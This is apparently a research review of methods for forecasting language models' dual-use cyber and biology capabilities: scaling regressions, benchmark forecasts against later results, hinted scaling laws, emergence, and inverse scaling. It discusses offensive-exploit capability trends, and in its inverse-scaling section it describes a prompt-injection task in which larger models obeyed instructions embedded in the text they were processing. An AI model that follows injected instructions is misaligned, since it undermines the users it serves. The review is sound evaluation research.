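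They began with the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and similar skills. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models, then the sum that varies most while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The first component, roughly an average of all the scores, explained nearly 80% of the variation between models. Adding a component for reasoning and one for programming raised this to about 97%.

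Each model m therefore gets three capability numbers, written together as S_m. Two equations connect them to compute and to a new benchmark:

S_m = θ_f × log(C_m) + ν_f

score = σ(β · S_m + α)

Here C_m is training compute and σ is the same S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues use. The terms θ_f and ν_f describe how efficiently each model family f turns compute into capability. The weights β and the constant α are specific to the new benchmark and are the same for every family. A family with poor training data may need ten times as much compute to reach a given S, but at that S it should do as well on the new benchmark as any other family.

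To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted it to 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 (8.4 × 10^22 FLOP) and predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. On tasks that earlier researchers had described as emergent, the scores followed smooth curves, and the capability numbers predicted them much better than training compute did. Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024, and the predictions held up when they checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B.

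The test in *Observational Scaling Laws* (Ruan et al., 2024) most relevant to cyber work covered agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. A regression fitted to weaker models accurately predicted the scores of the best 10% of models on two agent benchmarks, with programming ability weighted heavily. But those top models were only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and GPT-4 on the other, which is very few for a claim about agents in general.

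### Hazardous knowledge

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) used a similar method to find out which safety benchmarks merely track general capability. The benchmarks tested included the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity knowledge that an attacker could use. Ren and colleagues calculated a capability score for 26 chat models from twelve ordinary benchmarks, and had figures or estimates of training compute for 21 of the models. They then computed rank correlations, which equal 1 when two measures put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

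| WMDP questions | Correlation with general capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Chemistry | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.86 | 0.86 |

These figures have a minus sign in the paper because Ren and colleagues reversed the WMDP scores so that a higher number meant less hazardous knowledge.

These correlations are strong. Ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of only 0.68 with each other, although a single benchmark is a noisier measure than a score built from twelve. For multiple-choice tests of knowledge, then, general capability looked like a reliable predictor of cyber and biology scores in 2024.

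The wide range of models makes the correlation look more reliable than it is. Ren and colleagues included models ranging from a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to the 141-billion-parameter Mixtral 8x22B, and almost any test would rank those two in the same order. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks and gives the same warning about models released years apart. Forecasters usually care about differences between the strongest models, which are close in capability, and the correlation among those models may be much weaker.

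Correlations based on a handful of models can also disappear when more models are added. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, the correlation between scores on a broad academic exam and the ability to recognise harmless agent behaviour fell from 0.85 with the first nine models to 0.16 with twenty.

### Harder tests

WMDP no longer separates strong models well. According to *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026), Amazon's Nova 1.0 Pro and Nova 2.0 Lite both answer about 82% of its biology questions correctly. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in complex laboratory protocols, Nova 1.0 Pro scores 15% and Nova 2.0 Lite scores 29%. Expert virologists average 22% even with internet access. A forecaster with only WMDP scores would have missed the rise from below the expert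 average to above it.

The same thing happens in cybersecurity. *CyberCertBench* (2026) compares the knowledge scores of models of different sizes on easy, medium and hard questions. Scores generally rise with size, but at different rates on different exams. On questions from Cisco's networking certifications, larger models do consistently better at all three difficulty levels. On two general security tests, even small models answer nearly all the easy and medium questions, which leaves larger models little room to score higher.

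*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the flattening. Suppose an answer takes T tokens, all of which must be right, and the avoidable prediction error per token falls with compute C as L = A × C^(−α). Accuracy is then about e^(−L × T), which is an S-shaped curve against the logarithm of compute. Near the top of the curve, the failure rate is about L × T, so halving it takes 2^(1/α) times the compute, or roughly 90 times under the Chinchilla scaling law.

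A rise from 90% to 95% on a benchmark can mean a much larger rise in the success rate of a long attack. If an attack needed 20 successful steps in a row, it would work 12% of the time at 90% per step and 36% of the time at 95%. A forecaster who assumes that progress ends when a benchmark saturates could miss this difference.

Epoch AI has built a cyber version of its index that covers harder tasks. The general index contains almost no cyber benchmarks, so *Domain-specific ECI* fits a version with 34 more and then re-estimates each model's capability from its cyber scores alone. A model whose cyber index is above its general index is better at cyber tasks than its other scores would suggest. Comparing the two indices can reveal sudden jumps, such as that of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, but it can't show whether cyber skills improve faster than general ones over several years, because Epoch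 AI scales both indices to rise at the same overall pace.

### Dated forecasts and what happened

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used regressions to predict when the best models would reach particular benchmark scores. They compared six methods, each starting from either training compute or release date. Some predicted benchmark scores directly, while others first predicted a general measure of capability and then converted it into a score.

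The measure of general capability was either the first principal component of other benchmarks or an Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Elo ratings rise when a model beats strong opponents, as in chess.

The methods were tested on 38 models, sorted by release date into four groups. Each method was fitted to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and then to the first three to predict the fourth. The table gives the typical error for the best models, in percentage points.

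| General measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date may have an advantage because it reflects better methods as well as larger training runs. But this backtest is fairly weak support for long-range forecasts, because some of its prediction windows were only two months long and none of its six benchmarks involved agents or cyber tasks. Some of the data also look wrong, since Qwen2.5-72B is listed at 1% on hard mathematics problems and its predecessor at 38%.

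For their actual forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used release date and Elo ratings, which are public for nearly all leading models. They applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source software, and Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions. They made a "low-elicitation" forecast, which assumed a simple set of tools around the model, and a "high-elicitation" forecast, which also used the best publicly reported results.

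| | SWE-bench Verified | Cybench |
|---|---|---|
| Low-elicitation forecast for January 2026 | 54% | 55% |
| High-elicitation forecast for January 2026 | 87% | 66% |
| High-elicitation date for reaching 90% | March 2026 | December 2026 |
| 95% interval for that date | October 2025 to September 2027 | April 2026 to April 2029 |

They also forecast that agents would match human experts on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, around December 2026. The interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide to be useful for planning.

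The software forecast did well, as a model had passed 90% on SWE-bench Verified within about a month of the central date. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in Anthropic's 7 April 2026 report, according to *Claude Mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026).

Progress on Cybench was much faster than forecast. In results that Anthropic published with Mythos, Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) solved 89% of the tasks on the first attempt, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) solved all of them. AI World describes the Opus 4.6 result as success within 30 attempts, but Mythos solved every task on the first attempt in April. Models therefore passed 90% eight to ten months before the forecast's central date, at or before the start of the 95% interval.

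The size of the forecast error depends on whose scores one uses. Anthropic tests its models on 35 of the 40 tasks because of technical difficulties with the others. In April 2026, TakeOverBench's *Cyber-offense*, an online tracker, had not been updated for six months and still listed Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the record holder with 55%, which would have made the low-elicitation forecast look exactly right. LLM Stats' *CyBench* lists xAI's Grok-4.1 Thinking at 39%, so the fast progress did not extend to every developer.

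The forecast was probably too slow partly because it extrapolated from very low scores. In the simple setup, the best model had solved only 20% of Cybench. Ho and colleagues note that when few models do well on a benchmark, most of the data lie on the flat lower part of the curve, and the fit tends to overestimate the benchmark's difficulty. Few people had yet tried to get the most out of models on Cybench, either, and Pimpale and colleagues suggest this is why their two forecasts were so close. They also warned that leaving out the growth of inference compute might make their predictions too conservative.

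### Why models depart from the line

Developers can also train for cyber skills directly, and at least one had done so by 2025. Anthropic's earlier models had picked up these skills as a by-product of general training. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) reports that, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a small team worked on finding and patching vulnerabilities and avoided work that clearly favoured attackers. Sonnet 4.5 matched or beat Claude Opus 4.1, a more expensive model released two months earlier, on many cyber tests. The gain was large even on Cybench, a benchmark of attacks, where Sonnet 4.5 did better with one attempt per task than Opus 4.1 did with ten.

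A developer can also leave out training. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic avoided training Claude Opus 5 directly on offensive cyber tasks. Opus 5 finds vulnerabilities at nearly the rate of Claude Mythos 5 but is much worse at turning them into working exploits. A single cyber score averaging the two skills would not show this difference.

Specialisation matters most for small models. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a security model with 8 billion parameters that competes with much larger models on cyber benchmarks. In biology, specialisation can instead lower scores relative to general capability. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports that a Meta model built for programming scores at or below similarly capable open models on laboratory troubleshooting. Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that a general index can badly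 underestimate a specialised model, so a regression on that index gives little protection against a model trained for one dangerous purpose.

Better tools and more attempts can raise a score substantially without any change to the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple setup of Pimpale and colleagues, while the best public system built around the same model solved 62%. Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5 could reproduce 28.9% of the known vulnerabilities in the CyberGym benchmark on a budget of $2 per vulnerability, and 66.7% with 30 attempts at each, for about $45 per vulnerability. Neither change affects training compute, so both appear as scatter around the regression line.

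*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that training on tasks like those in the test can make scores look more predictable from compute while mixing the effect of compute with that of time. If newer models have had both more compute and more practice on test-like tasks, the regression will fit well but attribute gains from practice to compute. The paper groups models with similar pre-training compute and estimates what the best of them achieve after post-training. This is more useful for dual-use forecasts than an average, since a determined attacker would choose the best model available.

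### What another tenfold of compute would do

A regression across released models can greatly overstate the effect of compute alone. Ho and colleagues estimate that ten times the compute with unchanged training methods adds about nine points on Epoch AI's public index. But if training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 1.6 years, and better methods add about another 12 points in that time. A plot of leading models' scores against their compute would therefore show a gain of about 21 points for each tenfold increase.

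Even a nine-point gain in general capability does not necessarily bring the usual gain in cyber or biology scores. Scores on different benchmarks nearly always rise together. Krakauer (2026) found in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that all 28 correlations among eight benchmarks were positive. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible reasons, which would produce much the same scores: models may have one underlying ability that improves everything, or developers may work separately on many abilities because customers want them all.

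Epoch AI sees weak evidence of separate work on different capabilities in the Claude models, which are strong at agent tasks but less so at mathematics. Opus 5 fits a mixture of the two explanations, since it is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but not at exploiting them. If exploitation depends on targeted training, a tenfold increase in compute without that training would raise the exploit score by less than the regression predicts. To measure the effect of compute itself, researchers have to vary compute while keeping the rest of the training recipe fixed.

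### When compute is undisclosed

Regressions on general capability remain useful because leading developers often keep their training compute secret. The method of Ruan and colleagues needs only benchmark scores to place a closed model such as GPT-4 on the same scale as open ones. It can also convert that position into the compute a Llama 2 model would have needed to do equally well. A regulator could not use this figure to enforce a compute threshold, because it measures capability and does not reveal how much compute the developer used.

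This kind of regression can also work with few models. In a study of prompting techniques, Ruan and colleagues found that curves fitted to 12 well-chosen models nearly matched those fitted to all 47. Someone who designs a new biology or cyber test could run it on a dozen open models, fit a curve, and estimate what a stronger model would score before getting access to that model.

If a new model does far better on a cyber test than the regression predicts from its general score, testers have reason to look for specialised training or leaked test questions. If it does far worse, they should check whether it had suitable tools and enough attempts before concluding that it lacks the skill.

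## Controlled training series that predict larger models from smaller ones

Researchers can measure the effect of compute directly by training a series of models with the same architecture, data sources and training procedure, varying only the number of parameters and the amount of text. They fit a scaling law to the small models, use it to predict the performance of a larger model left out of the fit, and compare the prediction with the actual result.

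Released models differ in data, methods and post-training as well as compute. A controlled series holds these other factors fixed, so any difference between a small and a large model must come from scale or chance. But the resulting scaling law is established for only one training recipe, so a developer that changes its data or adds a new stage of training has to check whether the law still holds, usually by training another series.

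Controlled training series are practical because small runs need little compute. At its rated speed, a single A100 chip would finish a run of 10^20 FLOP in under four days but would need about ten years for a run of 10^23 FLOP.

### Predicting loss

Controlled series work best for predicting loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it did not see in training. Loss is the average of −ln(p), measured in nats, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

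Delphi is a large public series of training runs from the open-source project Marin. *Meta Models* (2026) describes Delphi's 88 runs, which share one recipe. The 81 runs used for fitting each took between 3 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^20 FLOP. The Delphi team kept the other seven for testing, and the largest of those used 10^23 FLOP, 333 times the largest budget used for fitting. According to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), the 81 smaller runs fall into seven compute budgets. Runs with the same budget differ in how compute is split between model size and the amount of training text.

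The Delphi team's forecast missed the loss of the seven test models by 0.018 nats on average, equivalent to misjudging the probability of a typical token by about 2%. The standard Chinchilla formula, fitted to the same small runs, missed by 0.149 nats, or about 16%. *Meta Models* reduced the average error to 0.009 nats by using a machine-learning model to correct the formula, but the error at 10^23 FLOP was still 0.032 nats, about six times the error at 10^21 FLOP.

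The choice of formula also mattered in Pythia, an older public series with eight model sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted two formulas to the five smallest sizes and used them to predict the other three. One formula let loss fall toward zero as models grow, and it underestimated the largest model's loss by 0.50 nats. The other included a constant for the part of text that no model can predict. Including this constant cut the average error on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, from 22% to 6% for models trained on the standard text and from 22% to 10% for models trained on text without duplicates.

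### Why smooth gains can look sudden

Low loss is not harmful in itself, so a forecaster has to convert it into success on tasks, which is much harder. In the documentation for Marin's Delphi model *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the developers note that accuracy stays near chance below about 10^21 FLOP, even while the probabilities behind the answers improve.

Researchers call an ability emergent when it seems to appear suddenly once models pass a certain scale. Some of this suddenness comes from the same arithmetic as in the 20-step attack. If a model gets each of T steps right independently with probability p, it completes the task with probability p^T.

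| Success rate per step | Task of 5 steps | Task of 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 59.0% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 77.4% | 7.7% |
| 0.98 | 90.4% | 36.4% |
| 0.99 | 95.1% | 60.5% |

With 50 steps, a rise in p from 0.90 to 0.99 lifts accuracy from about 0.5% to about 60%. Someone who tracked only the final score would see almost no change for a long time and then a sudden jump. Small tests make the jump look sharper. On a test of 40 such tasks, a model with a true success rate of 0.5% would solve none of them about 81% of the time, so its score would usually be the same as that of a model with no ability.

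Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this arithmetic into a general argument that emergence depends on the metric. They tested four OpenAI models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Performance jumped with scale when they counted only exactly correct answers, but improved smoothly when they scored the same answers by how many tokens would have to change to make them correct. They also generated more test problems and found that even the small models got some answers exactly right.

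Schaeffer and colleagues' second test used BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks on which other researchers had marked emergent abilities by hand. More than 92% of these cases appeared under two metrics that give no partial credit. One requires an exact match with a target answer, and the other checks whether the model's top choice on a multiple-choice question is right. They also made new abilities appear to emerge in image models by choosing a strict metric, such as one that gave credit only when a model classified every image in a set correctly.

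They note that errors are not really independent, so p^T is an approximation, and they do not claim that language models can never have emergent abilities. The independence assumption may be too pessimistic for agents, because an agent can notice a mistake and try again. If an agent with a success rate of 0.90 per step repaired half its errors, it would finish the 50-step task 7.7% of the time instead of 0.5%.

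### When the sharp metric is the relevant one

Changing the metric does not change what a model can do. An intruder whose exploit fails at the last step has not broken in, so partial credit for the earlier steps would be a misleading measure of harm. CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from a Georgetown University research centre, says that a model that can almost perform a task is often not much more useful than one that can't. Its example of a risk is a model that suddenly becomes able to find and exploit critical software vulnerabilities. Wei agrees in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that for many tasks people want an exactly correct answer.

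Smooth metrics could still be useful for prediction. If per-step success improves steadily, a forecaster can extrapolate it and calculate when models will start to complete the whole task. But Wei had seen no substantial evidence that anyone could do this with small models alone, and CSET notes that researchers devised the smooth metrics only after they had seen the jumps. *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares the problem to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle, whose jump height grows steadily while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. For many real tasks, though, nobody knows in advance which smaller skills to measure as the equivalent of jump height.

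Loss can also understate how quickly task performance improves. As p rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the avoidable error per step falls about tenfold. At the rate Fogelson and colleagues use for Chinchilla scaling, where halving this error takes about 90 times the compute, a tenfold reduction would take roughly four million times the compute. Yet Wei shows a sharp rise in performance between models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. Per-step success on such a task must be improving much faster than average text prediction, so a forecaster has to measure it on the task itself.

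Some jumps in performance remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and C-Eval, another exam, to test models at intermediate points in training. Whether performance was measured by accuracy, the probability the model gave to the correct answer, or the Brier score, a continuous measure of prediction error, it began to improve only once loss fell below a certain level.

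The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises the score that Schaeffer and colleagues used in part of their analysis. The score divides the overall change in performance by the typical change from one model to the next. Four models with accuracies of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would score 8.5, below the cutoff for emergence, despite the jump from 20% to 90%.

Chance is another possible cause of an apparent threshold. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained models on addition several times with different random seeds, which determine things like a model's starting parameters. On sums longer than those in training, the results fell into two clusters, whether the researchers measured exact match or a continuous quantity, the largest loss on any token of the answer. In a series with one run per size, a lucky run could therefore look like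 a threshold.

Schaeffer and colleagues seem right that many published jumps in performance came from harsh scoring, but such jumps can still be harmful and hard to foresee. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests checking whether a claimed jump survives a change of metric, prompt and subset of questions. A harder test for dual-use forecasts is whether anyone could have predicted the all-or-nothing score from the small models.

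### Hinted scaling laws

The Delphi team had tried to make such a prediction in two steps, first forecasting how well a larger model would predict the text of correct solutions and then converting that figure into accuracy. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, November 2026) tested this approach on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with worked solutions. Fitting both steps to small Delphi models produced a forecast that was almost a flat line at zero and missed the largest model's accuracy by 16 to 24 percentage points. The small models' accuracies were all near zero, so they gave no indication of how accuracy should rise in the second step.

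The Delphi team had avoided this problem by fitting the second step to stronger models from other developers, but a developer at the frontier has no stronger models to use. Even with such models, the forecasts in van Adrichem and colleagues' test were poor, because small errors in the first step became large errors in predicted accuracy.

Their alternative is to keep accuracy as the measure and make the test easier. They give each model a hint, whose strength they call H. At H = 0 the model takes the original test. They tried three kinds of hint:

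- **Truncation** puts the first part of a correct solution in the prompt. H is the fraction shown.
- **Masking** shows the whole solution with a random selection of words hidden. H is the fraction left visible.
- **Logit mixing** lets a stronger model, the teacher, influence each token. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and this method adds H times the teacher's logits to those of the model under test.

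The solutions must not contain the final answer, or a model could copy it. For the harder benchmarks, van Adrichem and colleagues had frontier models write correct solutions and then rewrite them to stop just before the answer. In a check, 4 of 600 solutions on one benchmark and 2 of 1,760 on the other still stated the answer.

Without hints, the Delphi models scored near zero on GSM8K up to 10^22 FLOP. Their accuracy rose smoothly as they were shown more of the solution, and larger models generally stayed ahead of smaller ones. With half of the solution's words visible, every model from 9 × 10^18 FLOP upward scored above 7%.

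More help also had much the same effect as more compute. Van Adrichem and colleagues could therefore describe both with one formula, here with B for the lower limit:

accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B) × σ(β₁ × C + β₂ × H + β₃))

C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute (or of the parameter count, for released model families), and σ is the S-shaped curve used for benchmark scores. A and B are the upper and lower limits of the curve. F is a floor, which lets accuracy stay flat until a model is strong enough to rise above it. The ratio β₂/β₁ relates the effect of hints to the effect of compute. If raising H from 0 to 0.5 had the same effect as a hundredfold increase in compute, for example, a model of 10^20 FLOP with that hint would score like a model of 10^22 FLOP without one. To forecast a large model's score, the researchers fit the formula to small models at every hint level, then enter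 the large model's compute and set H to zero.

Making a test easier with hints improves forecasts only if the hints reveal differences between weak models that don't show up on the original test. As a control, van Adrichem and colleagues gave models the right answer with probability H. Accuracy rose, but it rose by the same amount for every model that had scored zero without help, so the results contained no new information and the forecasts failed.

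#### The Delphi forecast

For the main test, they used Delphi models at twelve compute budgets, from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. The original series had only one seed at most budgets, so they trained more models to get three seeds at every budget except the largest. The teacher was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had the full solution in its context.

The largest Delphi model solves 25.9% of GSM8K problems. A hinted law fitted to models of at most 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of that model's compute, predicted this score to within 3 percentage points. A standard law fitted to the same models without hints was 13 points too low. Adding models of up to 10^22 FLOP reduced the standard law's error only to 12 points.

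The hinted result held across nine sets of small training models, with an average error of 3.3 points. The worst error was 6.6 points, when the largest fitted model had only 0.03% of the target's compute. With only the original seed at each budget, the average error rose to 10.2 points. The target is a single run, so part of any remaining error may be due to chance.

#### Results across model families

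Logit mixing requires a strong teacher that uses the same tokenizer as the model under test, and most released families have no such outside teacher. For wider comparisons, van Adrichem and colleagues instead averaged the forecasts from truncation and masking. They applied this average to Delphi and to four released model families from Alibaba and Google. Besides GSM8K, they used AIME, a mathematics competition for secondary-school students, and part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields.

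The hinted forecast had a median error of 4.3 percentage points, against 21 for the standard law. It was closer in 17 of 19 comparisons, which varied the model family and the number of models fitted. The standard law was sometimes far off. From two small Qwen2.5 models, it predicted that the largest would solve nearly 100% of the AIME problems, but that model solved 12%. The hinted forecast was off by 3 points.

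These comparisons favour hinting because they exclude cases in which every model already scores above zero, where a standard law has more usable data. On Delphi, when the target had more than ten times the compute of the largest fitted model, masking alone predicted much too little and truncation alone much too much. These errors happened to offset each other in the average, but they may not on another task.

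Van Adrichem and colleagues regard the shortage of public training series as their main limitation. Only Delphi was designed as a series with one recipe, so they can't tell how much of the error in the other families comes from their method and how much from differences in training. The method also needs verified solutions with reasoning that a model can follow, and they expect these to become harder to find for tests that the best models have not already mastered. The Delphi forecast was also retrospective, for a model trained with a hundredth of the EU's compute threshold.

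### Fitting easy and hard questions separately

A flat score can also hide two opposing trends that cancel out. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, looked for this in six multiple-choice tasks. On MMLU, they sorted 14,042 questions by how badly weaker models did on them. They measured performance by the probability a model gave the correct option, which reveals changes that accuracy misses.

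Performance on hard questions first fell with scale and then rose, while performance on easy questions rose, fell, and then rose again. These opposing trends roughly offset each other among weaker models, so the overall score hardly changed. The overall score began to rise sharply at about the point where performance on easy questions started to rise again.

The Slice-and-Sandwich forecasting method uses only models below the point where accuracy takes off. It divides the questions into three groups by difficulty and fits one curve to the easiest group and another to the hardest. It extends both curves to larger models, averages them, and converts the average into accuracy using a relation fitted to the smaller models. On MMLU, this method predicted the jump in accuracy, while an S-shaped curve fitted directly to accuracy did not. On arithmetic, the S-shaped curve gave a decent forecast,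 but only Slice-and-Sandwich predicted the acceleration.

Wu and Lo's idea of separating questions by difficulty is more convincing than their extrapolation. They fit the easy questions with a fifth-degree polynomial, which can follow several bends but may rise or fall sharply outside the data. They chose the degrees of their curves to suit the shapes they had seen. They also located the take-off by eye and cut the data there, just as performance on the easy questions was starting to rise. A forecaster whose largest model used a tenth of the compute at that cutoff might have seen performance on the easy questions still falling, and would have had little reason to predict a jump.

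The 56 models also came from many developers and differed in data and methods, so some of the bends may reflect those differences. Repeating the analysis on a controlled series like Delphi could settle whether scale alone produces the two trends. Wu and Lo acknowledge that other emergent abilities may not follow this pattern, and that tasks with written answers would need a different continuous measure.

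### Dual-use tasks remain untested

Both teams mention dangerous capabilities as a reason for their work. Van Adrichem and colleagues hope that laws for accuracy will help safety teams anticipate the scale at which such capabilities appear, and Wu and Lo give writing malicious code as an example of a capability one might want to foresee. But the evidence in these studies comes from mathematics and general-knowledge questions. Van Adrichem and colleagues say they did not try hinting on safety evaluations.

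Cybersecurity looks like the easier place to start, because testers can use flaws that already have a working exploit and draw the hints from it. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish it. Hints could also save money by reducing the number of attempts needed. On AIME, ranking seven weak models from one hinted attempt per problem was about as accurate as using five attempts without hints. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt by a frontier model at a long simulated attack run by the UK's AI Security Institute costs roughly $3,000 to $5,000.

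Small models may be too weak to benefit from truncation, though. Delphi models below 10^22 FLOP solved at most 12% of the GSM8K problems even when they were shown the whole solution up to the answer, so models this weak are unlikely to complete an attack even when given all but its last few commands. Logit mixing helps weak models more, but it requires a teacher model that can do the task, at least when shown the solution.

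In biology, a multiple-choice test such as WMDP would suit Slice-and-Sandwich, but success in a laboratory is harder to measure. CSET describes a RAND Corporation experiment in which groups of researchers, some with a language model and some without, spent hundreds of hours devising and scoring plans for biological attacks. There may be a continuous measure that predicts when a model would start to improve such plans, but finding it would not be straightforward. Hints are also a problem here, because a verified solution to a hazardous task is dangerous information.

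Post-training is a problem in both fields. The Delphi models have had only pre-training, but dual-use skills can depend heavily on post-training, as the gap between Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in writing exploits suggests. For a convincing test, researchers would give every model in a series the same post-training, use several seeds at each size, and publish a forecast for a set of cyber tasks before training the largest model.

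## Experiments in which more compute makes results worse

On some tasks, performance falls as model size, training compute or inference compute rises. This trend is called inverse scaling. Most forecasters assume that extra compute either helps or makes no difference. In U-shaped scaling, performance first falls and then rises as scale increases, and inverted-U scaling is the reverse.

A decline with training compute may be harder for users to avoid than a decline with inference compute. Users can tell a model to stop sooner if it does worse because it reasoned for too long, but they may have no easy way around a problem caused by something a larger model learned in training.

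Algorithmic progress is a separate trend in which a fixed capability takes less compute to reach over time. It moves forecast dates earlier, whereas inverse scaling would move them later if it lasted.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Early evidence came from TruthfulQA, a test of questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Larger models repeated the misconceptions more often than smaller ones. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues ran a public contest to find more such cases, with a top prize of $100,000, and described it in *Inverse Scaling* (2023).

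Contestants wrote tests of at least 300 examples and tried them on OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The organisers then ran the tests on other model series, including unreleased ones from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by exploiting one series' quirks. The models were trained with about 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. The organisers also paid people to answer a sample of each test, because a test with wrong answers marked as correct would show inverse scaling. People agreed with the marked answers at least 98% of the time on every winning test.

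Of 99 submissions, 11 won a third prize of $5,000. The organisers awarded no second or grand prize, in particular because many of the tasks did not show convincingly that failure would matter in the real world. They proposed four causes for the declines:

| Proposed cause | Winning tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model prefers memorised text to the instructions in the prompt | 4 | Memo Trap: end a famous quotation with a different word |
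| The model imitates common human errors | 1 | Modus Tollens: judge whether a simple logical deduction is valid |
| The model does an easier task that resembles the real one | 4 | NeQA: answer questions that contain "not" |
| Correct examples in the prompt share an accidental pattern | 2 | Hindsight Neglect: judge a bet by its odds when the examples also fit its outcome |

NeQA consists of ordinary multiple-choice questions with "not" inserted, which switches the right answer. One question asks what a beagle is not a type of, and offers "dog" and "pigeon". Small models got about half the questions right, no better than guessing. Beyond roughly 10^22 FLOP, many model series did worse than guessing, because they had learned to connect beagles with dogs but still answered as if the "not" were absent.

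A simple model of this is useful for forecasting. Let d be the share of questions on which a model makes the easy connection, and t the smaller share on which it also handles the "not". If it guesses whenever it can't make the connection, then

accuracy = t + (1 − d) / 2.

A model with neither skill scores 50%. With d at 0.8 and t at 0.1, accuracy falls to 20%, and with d at 1 and t at 0.9 it rises to 90%. Both skills improved throughout, but the score fell before it rose. The model that scores 20% also gives more informative answers than the one that scores 50%, since anyone who reversed its answers would be right 80% of the time. A dual-use test score well below chance should therefore worry a forecaster more than a score at chance.

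Two of the results collected by McKenzie and colleagues are relevant to software. One comes from the Prompt Injection task, in which a model has to repeat or capitalise sentences and ignore any instructions inside them. Performance improved up to about 10^21 FLOP and then got worse, as models became good enough at following instructions to follow those inside the sentences. McKenzie and colleagues thought this weakness was especially likely to persist with scale, but noted that developers might reduce it by training models to distinguish instructions from other text.

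The other result concerns Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. When the prompt contained code with subtle bugs, larger versions lost more accuracy than smaller ones, but they still wrote correct code more often, with or without the bugs. Absolute accuracy, which improved with size, is a better measure of what a model can do than the loss caused by the bugs.

### Five times more compute

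Some of the contest's declines soon reversed with more compute. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran all eleven tasks on Google's PaLM models with the original prompts and scoring. The largest PaLM had 540 billion parameters and was trained with about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly five times the most used for any model in the contest. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling. On six, performance fell and then rose as the models got larger, and on the remaining task it improved with every increase in size.

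With one solved example added to the prompt, accuracy on the four remaining tasks became U-shaped or flat as model size increased. When the example also included written-out reasoning, accuracy rose steadily with model size on four tasks, including NeQA, and was almost perfect at every size on Modus Tollens.

The most striking reversal came on Hindsight Neglect, where accuracy had fallen across three sizes of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 but GPT-4 scored 100%. A forecaster who had extended that trend would have predicted a score near zero. GPT-4 also did well on Into the Unknown, one of the four tasks on which PaLM had still been getting worse.

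But calling some of these results "U-shaped" overstates the recovery. The experiment tested only four sizes of PaLM, so an upturn can rest on a single model. On Memo Trap, NeQA and a task that requires copying text without correcting its errors, the largest PaLM still did worse than a small one. GPT-4 did worse on Memo Trap than every GPT-3 model. The largest models now use over 10^26 FLOP, more than 40 times PaLM's compute, so these experiments can't establish what happens at today's scale.

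Comparing models of different sizes also doesn't show whether training itself makes results worse. In *Emergent Inabilities?*, Michaelov and Bergen (2023) tested this on the Pythia models, which all learned from the same text. They measured each model's accuracy at eight points during training on ten of the prize tasks and two versions of TruthfulQA. On five of the twelve tests, accuracy clearly fell as training went on, and it fell faster in larger models. Partway through training, the largest model was still among the best at copying text that contained errors, but it later got worse at it.

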